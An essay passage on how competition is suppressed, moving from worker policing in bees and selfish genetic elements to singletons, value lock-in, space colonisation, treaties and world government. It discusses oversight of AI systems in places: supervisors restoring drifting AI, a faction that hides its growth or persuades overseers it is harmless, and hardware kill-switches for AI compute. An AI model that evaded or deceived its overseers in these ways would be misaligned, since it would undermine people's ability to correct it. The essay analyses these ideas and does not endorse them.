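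Policing also discourages workers from laying in the first place, though not because they fear punishment. Over many generations, workers that waste effort on doomed eggs leave fewer copies of their genes than workers that feed the queen's young. In a review, Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate what would happen without policing. A worker who lays gains a chance of having sons, but the colony loses her labour. In a large colony these effects balance when the share of workers that lay is

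(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*),

where *r* is the relatedness among workers. For honeybees this gives 0.7/1.3, or 54%. Even if the queen had mated only once and *r* were 0.75, the share would be 14%. Family ties alone would therefore make most workers cooperate, but they can't explain why almost all of them do.

### The comparison across ten species

In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested this idea on the honeybee and nine species of wasp. They counted workers with active ovaries in colonies with and without a queen. A colony that has lost its queen stops policing and raises a last batch of males before it dies out. The table shows five of the ten species. The effectiveness of policing is how much less likely worker-laid eggs are to survive than the queen's eggs.

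| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, with a queen | Workers with active ovaries, without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

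Across all ten species, fewer workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective, with a correlation of −0.94. Hamilton's rule predicts that workers lay less when they are more closely related, and this held in colonies without a queen, where nobody polices. In colonies with a queen, more closely related workers were more likely to lay, but policing also tends to be weaker in species whose workers are closely related.

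Ten species is a small sample, and biologists have disagreed about why policing evolved. In *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, Hammond and Keller (2004) argue that their colleagues had neglected another benefit of policing, that a colony works better if its workers don't spend time breeding. They analysed 50 species and found no effect of relatedness on whether queens or workers produced the males. Wenseleers and Ratnieks later analysed 90 species and did find an effect. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of adult males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to each other's, and 14% in the other species. Both explanations could be partly right, since hornets police each other even though their queens usually mate once.

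In some species, workers outcompete the queen in producing males. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that workers produced about 85% of the males in the colonies studied, and at least four out of five of those colonies still had a queen.

### The parliament of genes

Similar policing takes place inside the genome. Selfish genetic elements are pieces of DNA that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome. For example, some X chromosomes in fruit flies kill the sperm that carry a Y chromosome. The male then has mostly daughters, all of whom inherit his X. This harms his other genes, because he produces less sperm and because sons, being scarce, would have had more offspring on average than daughters.

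The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that a "parliament of genes" would stop this. When one gene cheats, almost every other gene in the animal loses, so a mutation in any of them that disables the cheat can spread. Leigh called the few genes that benefit a cabal, and the rest the commonwealth.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled this contest. A selfish gene changes some trait of the animal and so gets into a share (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring instead of half. The change costs the animal a share *c* of its offspring, and a gene that suppresses it costs a share *s*. The results are

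the selfish gene spreads if *c* < *t*(1 − *c*)

the suppressor spreads if *s* < *c*.

Suppose a selfish gene gets into 75% of an animal's offspring, so *t* is 0.5, but reduces the number of offspring by a fifth. It spreads because the loss of 0.2 is less than the transmission gain of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A suppressor that reduces the number of offspring by 1% then spreads too, and the selfish gene disappears once it has lost its advantage. If the selfish gene reduced the number of offspring by only half a percent, suppressing it would not be worthwhile, but it would do the animal little harm.

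Mildly selfish genes are also likely to become more harmful. Versions that distort the trait more get into more offspring, so they replace the milder ones until they do more damage than suppressing them would. In the model, suppressors spread faster when the distortion is stronger.

New selfish genes keep arising, so Scott and West also calculated the average distortion over long periods. If selfish genes and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, and the cabal makes up a share *θ* of the genome, the average is roughly

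*k* × *θ* / (1 − *θ*),

where *k* is the distortion that an unsuppressed selfish gene causes. They estimate that the genes in a woman that would gain from having more daughters make up about 4% of her genome. The average distortion would then be about 4% of *k*. If the cabal were half the genome, the average would be the whole of *k*, and the parliament would give no protection. Alexander made a similar point about people when he said that coordination fails if those who want it have less than half of the available force.

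There is good evidence of hidden conflicts like these. When biologists cross two species of fruit fly, the hybrids sometimes have far more daughters than sons, apparently because they inherit a selfish gene without its suppressor. One suppressor of a sex-ratio distorter spread through a whole population in about five generations. But the model assumes that suppressors that do little harm to the organism can arise. It also covers only genes that gain by changing a trait of the animal, which excludes some of the best-known selfish genes, those that get into more sperm without changing anything else.

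### Cheats that survive

One of these cheats is Segregation Distorter, a group of fruit-fly genes that kills sperm carrying the rival version of their chromosome. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) looked for resistance in 90 fly strains. They found that it came mainly from suppressors elsewhere in the genome, rather than from loss of the DNA sequence that makes sperm vulnerable. Segregation Distorter is usually rare in the wild, but it has not disappeared. *Ancient gene drives* describes other selfish genes that may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years.

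Cancer is the same failure at the level of cells. A mutation lets a cell keep dividing despite signals to stop, and its descendants multiply. Further mutations can make some of them grow faster or spread through the body, so natural selection operates inside the patient. This evolution usually starts again in the next patient, because the tumour dies with the body. A few cancers avoid this limit because their living cells can pass from one animal to another, as happens in dogs and Tasmanian devils.

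Insects also evade policing. Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other bees do not recognise as worker-laid, possibly because they smell like a queen's eggs. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill their queen. In one stingless bee species, some larvae in the small cells meant for workers develop into dwarf queens instead. Dwarfs make up 86% of the queens these colonies raise but head only 22% of colonies.

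Selection may never favour complete suppression of cheating. West and colleagues note that each further increase in policing often brings a smaller benefit. Suppose doubling policing effort reduces cheating from 10% to 1%, and doubling it again reduces it to 0.1%. The second doubling takes twice as much additional effort as the first and prevents a tenth as much cheating. A body or colony that tolerates a little cheating may outcompete one that devotes everything to preventing it.

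### Policing without a ruler

Imperfect suppression can still last a very long time. Complex cells have existed for well over a billion years, animals for more than 500 million and ants for more than 100 million. Competition among their parts never quite stopped, but it rarely became dominant again. Even very old partnerships can end, though. A few parasites have lost their mitochondria, and several lineages have lost their chloroplasts.

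Much of the policing in biology is mutual, unlike the rule of a single gardener with no rivals that Alexander wanted. Honeybee workers choose which eggs to eat without direction from the queen, and no single gene controls the others. Queens do much of the policing in some small colonies, such as those of the Asian paper wasp, but it is much less effective there.

Mutual policing also suggests a way to keep competition from eliminating people who, like Fehr and Gächter's students, pay to punish cheats. Worker bees don't have this problem, because a bee that eats another worker's egg helps to raise a closer relative. People or machines could try to make their policing last by rewarding those who do it, as Törbel did when it let an official keep half of the fines.

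However, bees lived in closely related family groups before policing evolved. Wenseleers and Ratnieks think that high relatedness was probably necessary for worker behaviour to evolve at all, even though policing now does most to maintain it. West and colleagues go further, arguing that policing played only a limited part in the transitions to multicellular bodies and insect colonies. None of this evidence shows that policing can unite unrelated individuals into a single body or colony.

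Even unrelated partners can use sanctions to enforce cooperation. Soybean plants feed the bacteria in their root nodules in exchange for nitrogen, and they cut off resources to nodules whose bacteria don't supply it. The plant and the bacteria can still live without each other. This trading relationship with penalties seems a closer biological parallel for rival states or independent groups of machines than the relationship between cells in one body.

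### Competition between wholes

The bodies and colonies that suppressed internal competition were themselves competing with other bodies and colonies. Rainey describes an experiment that shows how much competition between groups can matter. Biologists filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which together looked yellow. The green ones grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours, the biologists discarded half of the bacterial communities and used each remaining one to start two new ones.

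When the researchers chose the surviving communities at random, green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, both colours survived. The bacteria were the same in both cases, so only selection among communities held back the faster green type.

A singleton would have no rivals, so if its internal policing decayed, no better-policed civilisation would be there to replace it. A cancer kills one animal while others of its species live on, but a failure that destroyed a singleton could destroy everything. This is a serious weakness in the precedent, but it isn't decisive, because a government or a machine could look for signs of decay and correct them, whereas cells can't foresee cancer. In the experiment, too, the pressure that preserved the yellow communities came from people who measured the result and acted on it, which a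 singleton would have to do to itself.

The need for rival wholes also makes these transitions a less hopeful precedent, because they moved competition to larger units instead of ending it. The parts also lost much of their independence. A worker bee has given up almost all reproduction, and a skin cell exists only to serve the body. If people became parts of a successful whole in this way, they might keep only the freedoms that made it more competitive.

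Biologists also see mainly the successes. If most early attempts at forming a body collapsed because of cheats, they would have left few traces, so we can't infer from the record whether one attempt in ten succeeded or one in a million. Permanent bodies did evolve separately in several groups, including animals, brown algae and fungi, so success wasn't a unique accident. Slime moulds and birds that help raise each other's young show where the process can stall, but a lineage whose suppression failed completely would probably be missing from the record.

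### Humans and their AI systems

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry counted the change from primate groups to human societies as a major transition. West and colleagues don't, because people can reproduce without belonging to a particular society, and human societies still have many internal conflicts. In *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2023), Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues see more of a resemblance to a major transition. They argue that early humans came to depend on each other and eventually formed egalitarian societies that suppressed competition among their members.

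Rainey thinks it very unlikely that societies will become individuals in the way that beehives have. One society may replace another, but societies don't produce offspring societies that resemble them. A government could force people into closed groups and split the successful ones, but he thinks individuals would break the rules as soon as enforcement stopped. A group would be much more like a hive if only one woman in it could have children, a prospect Rainey calls horrific.

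Rainey considers a merger between humans and AI much easier to bring about. A law could require everyone to carry an AI device that learns from its owner, and require parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Children would inherit both a human and an AI component. Pairs that worked well would leave more pairs like themselves, and each partner would gradually depend more on the other. Rainey thinks the law might eventually become unnecessary, because selection on the pairs would make each partner's reproduction depend on the other's. He also warns that governments or religious groups could alter what parents pass on.

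Mitochondria reach new bodies mainly through their host's offspring, so they do well only if the host does. Selection favors helpfulness less strongly in partners that can also spread directly between hosts, and West and colleagues report that bacteria in several lineages became cooperative as they lost that ability. Today's AI systems spread almost entirely in the direct way, with a company sending the same model to millions of customers. The model's success doesn't depend on how many children those customers have. For AI to be inherited as mitochondria are, Rainey's law would have to stop companies from overwriting the inherited software with something that sold better.

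Selection on families would also be slow. Thirty-five rounds took the bacteria about ten weeks, while 35 human generations would take around 900 years. Rainey expects AI that learns from its users to make people and AI depend on each other sooner. But dependence alone doesn't remove conflict, because a person may be unable to work without an AI system that mainly serves the company selling it.

Some newer work compares close human–AI partnerships with the major transitions. Even if a person and an AI system reproduced as one unit, they might not think as one, and Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation would make them a single mind.

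## A single authority and its alternatives

Honeybees came to police each other without planning to, but agents that can plan might act sooner. Bostrom asks what such agents should do if they foresee that competition will eliminate consciousness or play. He finds only two possible solutions, which are to prevent agents without those traits from arising or to change the conditions of success so that agents with them prosper. He thinks the first would fail and that only a singleton could carry out the second.

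### Why a ban on dangerous variants is not enough

Random copying errors would be fairly easy to prevent. Engineers could encrypt a machine's control system so that almost any random change would disable it, and they could check each copied mind against the original before running it. But learning can also produce new kinds of agent. A mind may grow more ruthless as it matures, adopt an ideology, or change unpredictably when it gains a new ability. Bostrom thinks a society could rule out all such surprises only by forbidding experiment, self-improvement and social reform, and he considers such a future bad in itself. A ban would also come too late, because some people alive today are already willing to give up leisure to get ahead.

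He would still use narrow bans where they have few drawbacks and the danger is clear, such as a law against building powerful AI systems hostile to human values. Otherwise he prefers taxes and subsidies. Banning uploads from renting software that thinks for them would be wasteful, because renting is often the most productive method. A tax would limit renting to the tasks where it is most valuable, and the government could spend the revenue on minds that keep their abilities intact.

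Such a tax would act like the leaky inheritance in the growth example. If one type's resources grow at 3% a year and another's at 2%, a tax that moves 0.5% of the faster type's wealth to the slower type each year would hold the faster type at half of total wealth. A 1% tax would shrink its share towards nothing. Bostrom doesn't want to shrink it that much, because agents with no inner life may be harmless or useful. Robots that own property but feel nothing could leave everyone else better off if they increased total wealth.

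Such a tax is hard to keep when a neighbouring country doesn't have one. The taxed country grows at 2.5% a year, while its neighbour, where the faster type has taken over, grows at 3%. If the two start level, the neighbour is 99 times as large after about 920 years. With copyable minds the gap might be fifty points instead of half a point, and the same lead would take about nine years. Selection now acts between countries, and the taxed country can keep up only by dropping its policy. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep such a policy for long, because it has no neighbours.

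### What property rights leave out

An economist might object that nobody needs the tax. Governments don't usually tax investment to protect people who like holidays, and those who value a rich inner life could pay for it themselves. Bostrom gives three reasons why this might not be enough:

1. Courts don't enforce property rights perfectly. Powerful rivals could rob others in a coup, in many small attacks, or by lobbying for unfair laws. Even perfect courts would not protect the cosmic commons, which nobody owns yet.
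2. The owners' values may drift, so that their wealth gradually passes to people who want other things.
3. Each person may leave the cost of preserving such people to others, as in his example of a million people who never pay into a fund.

Technology might deal with the second problem, and a contract that takes effect only when everyone signs might deal with the third. Unclaimed space is a harder problem, because a court can protect an owner only after somebody has decided who owns what.

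### What would count as a singleton

A singleton could be a government, but it could also be a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans or, Bostrom adds, an uploaded person who became superintelligent and took over the world. A civilisation whose members had all come to share the same basic values would also count.

His strangest candidate for a singleton is a self-enforcing moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people obey it and can check on each other, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everyone has joined without anyone being in charge. This definition of a singleton is so broad that nearly any arrangement strong enough to stop the race would qualify. That makes it easier to accept that only a singleton could control evolution, but it leaves open whether doing so requires a ruler.

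Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, because political units have grown from bands to states to international alliances. Assadi sees the same trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only about a thousandth of the roughly one billion years left before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

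A single authority could come about by consent or by conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%. A similar leap could take a country from 15% to 95%, unless its rivals made the leap at about the same time. The political scientist Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, thinks nuclear weapons have ended conquest as a way to form larger states, because they make countries easier to destroy but much harder to conquer.

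### How values could last

Lock-in occurs when a set of values or institutions becomes able to persist indefinitely. No government has achieved this, partly because a constitution leaves out much of what its drafters meant and their successors disagree with them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI able to do all human work could remove these obstacles. An institution might then pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

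In outline, it could work like this:

1. The founders store their values as a mind that understands them, such as an AI system or an upload, since a written text would lose too much.
2. Many separate sites keep copies, compare them regularly and repair any errors.
3. AI systems that run the courts and the police consult the stored mind when a rule is unclear.
4. Supervisors restore any system that drifts to an earlier state.
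5. The institution holds so much economic and military power that nobody can overthrow it.

Suppose there are ten sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction per century, and the survivors rebuild any site that is lost. The chance of losing all ten in the same century is one in 10^20. Over a billion years, the risk is about one in ten trillion. This estimate assumes that disasters strike the sites independently, so it leaves out the risk of a flaw in the original design or a rebellion that reaches every site at once.

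The scheme also requires engineers to build AI systems that reliably do what the founders meant, and it would preserve a tyrant's aims just as effectively as anyone else's. If the founders made a moral mistake, the institution might repeat it forever.

Restoring old versions prevents drift but discards what a mind has learned since. Bostrom suggests a compromise he calls a safety pact. Before changing itself, a mind gives someone it trusts, perhaps a copy of itself, the power to undo the change within a certain time. The trusted party undoes the change if it thinks the earlier mind would have disapproved. This works better against sudden changes than slow ones, because each small step of a slow change may look acceptable to an overseer who approved the last one.

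### Competition inside the singleton

Officials in a singleton would still compete for posts, and departments for money. Carlsmith points out that selection happens at many levels, among firms, factions and ideas, and asks whether a government would have to stop all of it. If competition favours those who value power for its own sake, it is especially dangerous inside an organisation with more power than everyone else combined.

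Bostrom answers that a singleton could allow most competition and intervene only when it threatened the constitution or the agents the singleton was meant to protect. It might have separate tax codes for different kinds of agent and ban only the most dangerous. But it would have to recognise threats while it was still stronger than whoever posed them. A faction that hid its growth, or persuaded the overseers that it was harmless, could get past this defence.

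### Law across light-years

The philosopher Torres (2018) argues in the popular science magazine Nautilus that space is too large for any government to keep order. The planet Gliese 581 d is about 20 light-years away, so news of a revolt there would take about 20 years to reach Earth. Police ships flying at a quarter of the speed of light would then take another 80 years to arrive.

Torres expects settlers to develop into different species with different languages and beliefs, and to lose trust in each other. Each group would then arm in case of attack, and its neighbours would see the weapons as a threat and arm too. Threats of retaliation might not deter attacks, because with billions of civilisations, victims might not know who had attacked them, and a powerful enough weapon could leave nobody to retaliate. Torres concludes, in a journal article quoted in the blog post *Thomas Hobbes in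 Space* (2018), that the longer people delay colonising space, the better.

Torres's essay took its inspiration from Deudney, who sees danger much closer to Earth. In *Dark skies*, Deudney predicts that settling Mars and the asteroids would probably create a lawless system of separate worlds, highly prone to total war, in which Earth would have many disadvantages. For example, settlers who could move asteroids could drop them on their enemies.

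In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Ćirković replies that Torres treats very different distances alike. Messages within the Solar System take minutes or hours, a delay he considers trivial. Delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. Only delays of thousands or millions of years would have some of the effects Torres describes. He also dismisses galaxy-destroying weapons as fantasy, since tearing the Milky Way apart would take more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if their entire mass were converted.

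Like Hanson, Ćirković expects defenders to have the advantage in interstellar war. Defenders could also destroy whatever the attackers came to steal, and attackers could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. He adds that minds that no longer reproduce biologically would lose the aggression that natural selection produced in humans. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that machines built to make spaceships would defeat machines built to make paperclips, and then spread their own values through the universe. If that happened, selection would still operate, and it would favour expansion.

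Bostrom proposes that every colonist have a basic desire to obey the singleton's constitution, which would require them to give their descendants the same desire. Safety standards would rise with technology, so that the chance of a colony defecting approached zero. The singleton could put off large-scale colonisation until it knew how to do this.

How quickly the chance must fall depends on how fast colonies multiply. Suppose the first colony has a one in 10,000 chance of defecting, and the number of colonies doubles each generation. If the chance stays the same, at least one colony will probably have defected within 13 or 14 generations. If the chance halves each generation, this offsets the doubling, so each generation adds one in 10,000 to the total risk. Seventy doublings would then produce about 10^21 colonies at a total risk of only about 0.7%. But each colony in the last generation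 would need a chance of defecting of only about one in 10^25, and the calculation counts only defections at the founding.

Loyal neighbours might be able to contain a rebel colony without help from Earth, long before news of the revolt reached it. If holding a system takes far fewer resources than seizing one, the neighbours might be unable to retake the colony, but they could still stop it from seizing their systems. The danger would be greatest at the frontier, where a rebel colony could expand into empty systems and outrun any pursuit, as Hanson's colonists do.

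### Alien rivals

By Bostrom's definition, a world government would stop being a singleton if it came within reach of an independent alien civilisation. In a 2021 paper on loud aliens, which Hanson also calls "grabby", he and several colleagues tried to estimate how soon that could happen. They argue that if intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear much later than now, on planets that stay habitable for far longer than Earth, so humans seem to have arrived early. They suggest that intelligent life must appear before a deadline, because expanding civilisations eventually fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers.

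Their model has three quantities. They estimate the number of unlikely steps from Earth's history. They estimate the rate at which such civilisations appear by treating humanity's date as typical, and they infer the speed of expansion from the fact that nobody has seen any aliens. On these estimates, loud aliens already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If planets rarely stay habitable for so long, there is less to explain. Carlsmith finds it more natural to think that life is extremely rare.

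If such aliens exist, a temporary delay would matter much less than a permanent policy of slow expansion. Suppose both civilisations expand at half the speed of light, and the singleton waits a million years to perfect its laws. The border between them shifts by 250,000 light-years, a tenth of the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. A permanent speed limit could lose far more territory, because a faster civilisation can go around a slower one. Ćirković argues that staying home forever would leave the whole universe to species whose values might be much worse than ours.

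### Agreements among many powers

Assadi considers two alternatives to world government. Many powers might make agreements strong enough to stop harmful competition, or defence might become so strong that each community could ignore its rivals. Countries have already made some useful agreements without a world government, such as the one limiting CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Such agreements can fail even among rational parties. Assadi follows the political scientist James Fearon in focusing on two obstacles, private information and the difficulty of making binding promises.

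For example, suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10 units. War is then worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second, so both would prefer any settlement that gives the first between 50 and 70. Now suppose the first state has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 85%. It expects 75 from fighting, but the second state, which doesn't know about the weapon, won't offer more than 70. Revealing the weapon would make a deal possible, but the second state might then learn how to defeat it.

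Technology could help states negotiate. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi suggests that states might use such proofs to release only the facts a negotiation requires, and that reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader is. But technology might also make deception easier.

Even without secrets, a state that receives 60% of the territory may become strong enough to take the rest later. One remedy is escrow, in which each side deposits money with a third party and forfeits it if caught cheating. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for climate treaties. If cheating brings in $10 billion and inspectors catch it a quarter of the time, the deposit must exceed $40 billion to deter it. Someone must also hold the money safely. Computer networks can already do this without a bank, although Assadi notes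 that criminals have been the main users.

Another idea is for rivals to jointly build robots that would enforce the treaty autonomously. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not sabotaged the design, and a 2015 programming contest shows how hard that could be. Contestants wrote legitimate-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads, with a trick hidden in the code. The winning program worked correctly in tests, but during a real inspection it could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

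Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid these problems by showing each other their code and rewriting themselves to keep their promises. Assadi doubts this, because a system built like today's may understand its own workings about as poorly as people understand their brains.

Bargaining would also be easier if rivals wanted less from each other. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so greater wealth could make fighting less attractive. Assadi warns that this diminishing value of money is a fact about present human psychology and might not last. An agent that wanted unlimited resources would never have enough, and a locust would reject even a perfectly enforceable treaty.

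### Communities that can ignore their rivals

The people of the Andaman Islands kept hunting and gathering while farmers took over the mainland, because for most of history farmers had no ships that could reach them. They needed no treaty, and Assadi offers them as a possible precedent for strong defence, though their protection ended when navigation improved.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to create such protection deliberately. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority, such as secure software and better protection against pandemics. He prefers this to trusting a single group with overwhelming power, because that group may turn out to be bad or become bad later.

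Strong defences would let a community keep its music and holidays without fear of conquest, but they would not give it any of the unclaimed resources, so its share of the total could still shrink towards nothing.

### A lower bound

Assadi combines the three safeguards in a formula. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

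For illustration, suppose the three chances are 70%, 60% and 50%. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least their product, 21%. It could be higher because a safeguard may exist and still fail, as when a world government could stop a harmful race but doesn't. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, the lower bound falls to about 17%.

The later chances are conditional on the earlier outcomes, which can change the bound considerably. Distrust that prevents a world government may also prevent treaties. If the chance of having no strong agreements, given no world government, were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the bound would rise to about 32%.

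To bring the bound below 1%, someone would need to be at least 99% sure of one safeguard, or about 78% sure of each in turn, so Assadi thinks people need very confident beliefs to dismiss the danger. They could also reject the premise that an evolutionary future is inevitable without the three safeguards. If good agents can copy any winning strategy, or technology changes too quickly for selection to act, people might still get much of what they want. An evolutionary future isn't always a catastrophe, so 21% is not an estimate of the chance of disaster.

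Each safeguard also has to last. A world government with a 1% chance of collapse per century would have an even chance of surviving about 6,900 years, which is much less time than a flight across the galaxy would take.

### The price of preventing competition

Carlsmith wants some limits on competition but finds the necessary measures frightening. A government might have to forbid people to create agents with certain values, and restrict reproduction, economic growth, weapons, new technology and space travel. He compares this to the Greek god Cronus, who swallowed his children because he expected one of them to overthrow him. People who call for such control usually picture their favourite version of it, but they may get a much worse one.

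The worst form of a single authority is a permanent tyranny. Bryan Caplan, quoted by Assadi, argues that a world dictatorship could be more stable than any earlier one, because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with and its economy could stagnate without falling behind anybody. Bostrom similarly argues that rivals may overtake or invade ordinary bad governments, some of their people emigrate, and successful neighbours inspire reform, but that none of this can happen to a singleton.

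Even a well-meaning world government might decay. Hanson argues in *Will World Government Rot?* (2021) that firms, legal systems and large software systems tend to get worse with age, much as animals do, and that a world government would have no younger competitor to replace it. A long-lasting AI system could return to an earlier version of itself, but that wouldn't necessarily help it deal with new circumstances.

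Ćirković objects to the goal as well as the risks. He says that if diversity leads to war, the argument for stopping diversity in space applies equally on Earth, where enemies can reach each other much more easily. He attributes the worst atrocities in history to attempts to impose uniformity, and he values the freedom to become different for its own sake.

In a rough comparison using the illustrative figures, the chance that both other safeguards are missing without a world government is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. If value erosion and lasting tyranny are equally bad, a world government that was certain to prevent value erosion would therefore reduce the total danger only if it had less than a 30% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. If unchecked competition would probably turn out tolerably well, the acceptable chance of tyranny is much lower. Assadi suggests that encouraging agreements may be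 more promising than encouraging world government.

### How small a singleton could be

Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that the people living under it would hardly notice, whereas much of this criticism assumes a government that runs everything. The machine would enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise leave people to live as they liked. It could permit experiments because it could still step in later if one became dangerous.

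Other proposals divide power as well as limit it. Deudney thinks world government should consist of mutual restraints rather than a giant state. For example, an international agency could hold part of the nuclear launch codes and release it only under agreed conditions. *Brightening the Skies*, by the planetary scientist Crawford (2022), recommends a federation that would deal only with problems that nations can't solve alone. Crawford challenges those who reject any world government to explain how else they would manage global dangers, since the United Nations leaves its members free to follow their own interests.

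Buterin, too, would accept a narrow central power in an emergency. He suggests that large AI computers could contain a chip that stops them unless three international bodies all sign a permission each week. The permission would cover all of these machines or none, so the bodies couldn't use it to favour a friend. He imagines using the chips to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

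These schemes work best for things that are large and hard to hide, such as missiles and data centres. A ban on secretly copying minds or building self-copying spaceships would be much harder to enforce with such limited oversight. Even a government that forbids only one thing has to be able to find it anywhere and defeat anyone who refuses to give it up. To enforce a ban on copying minds, its inspectors would need access to every computer that could run one.

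Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies within its borders. People could then compare them and move between them, and a badly run society might lose its residents to a better one, but nobody could leave the singleton itself.
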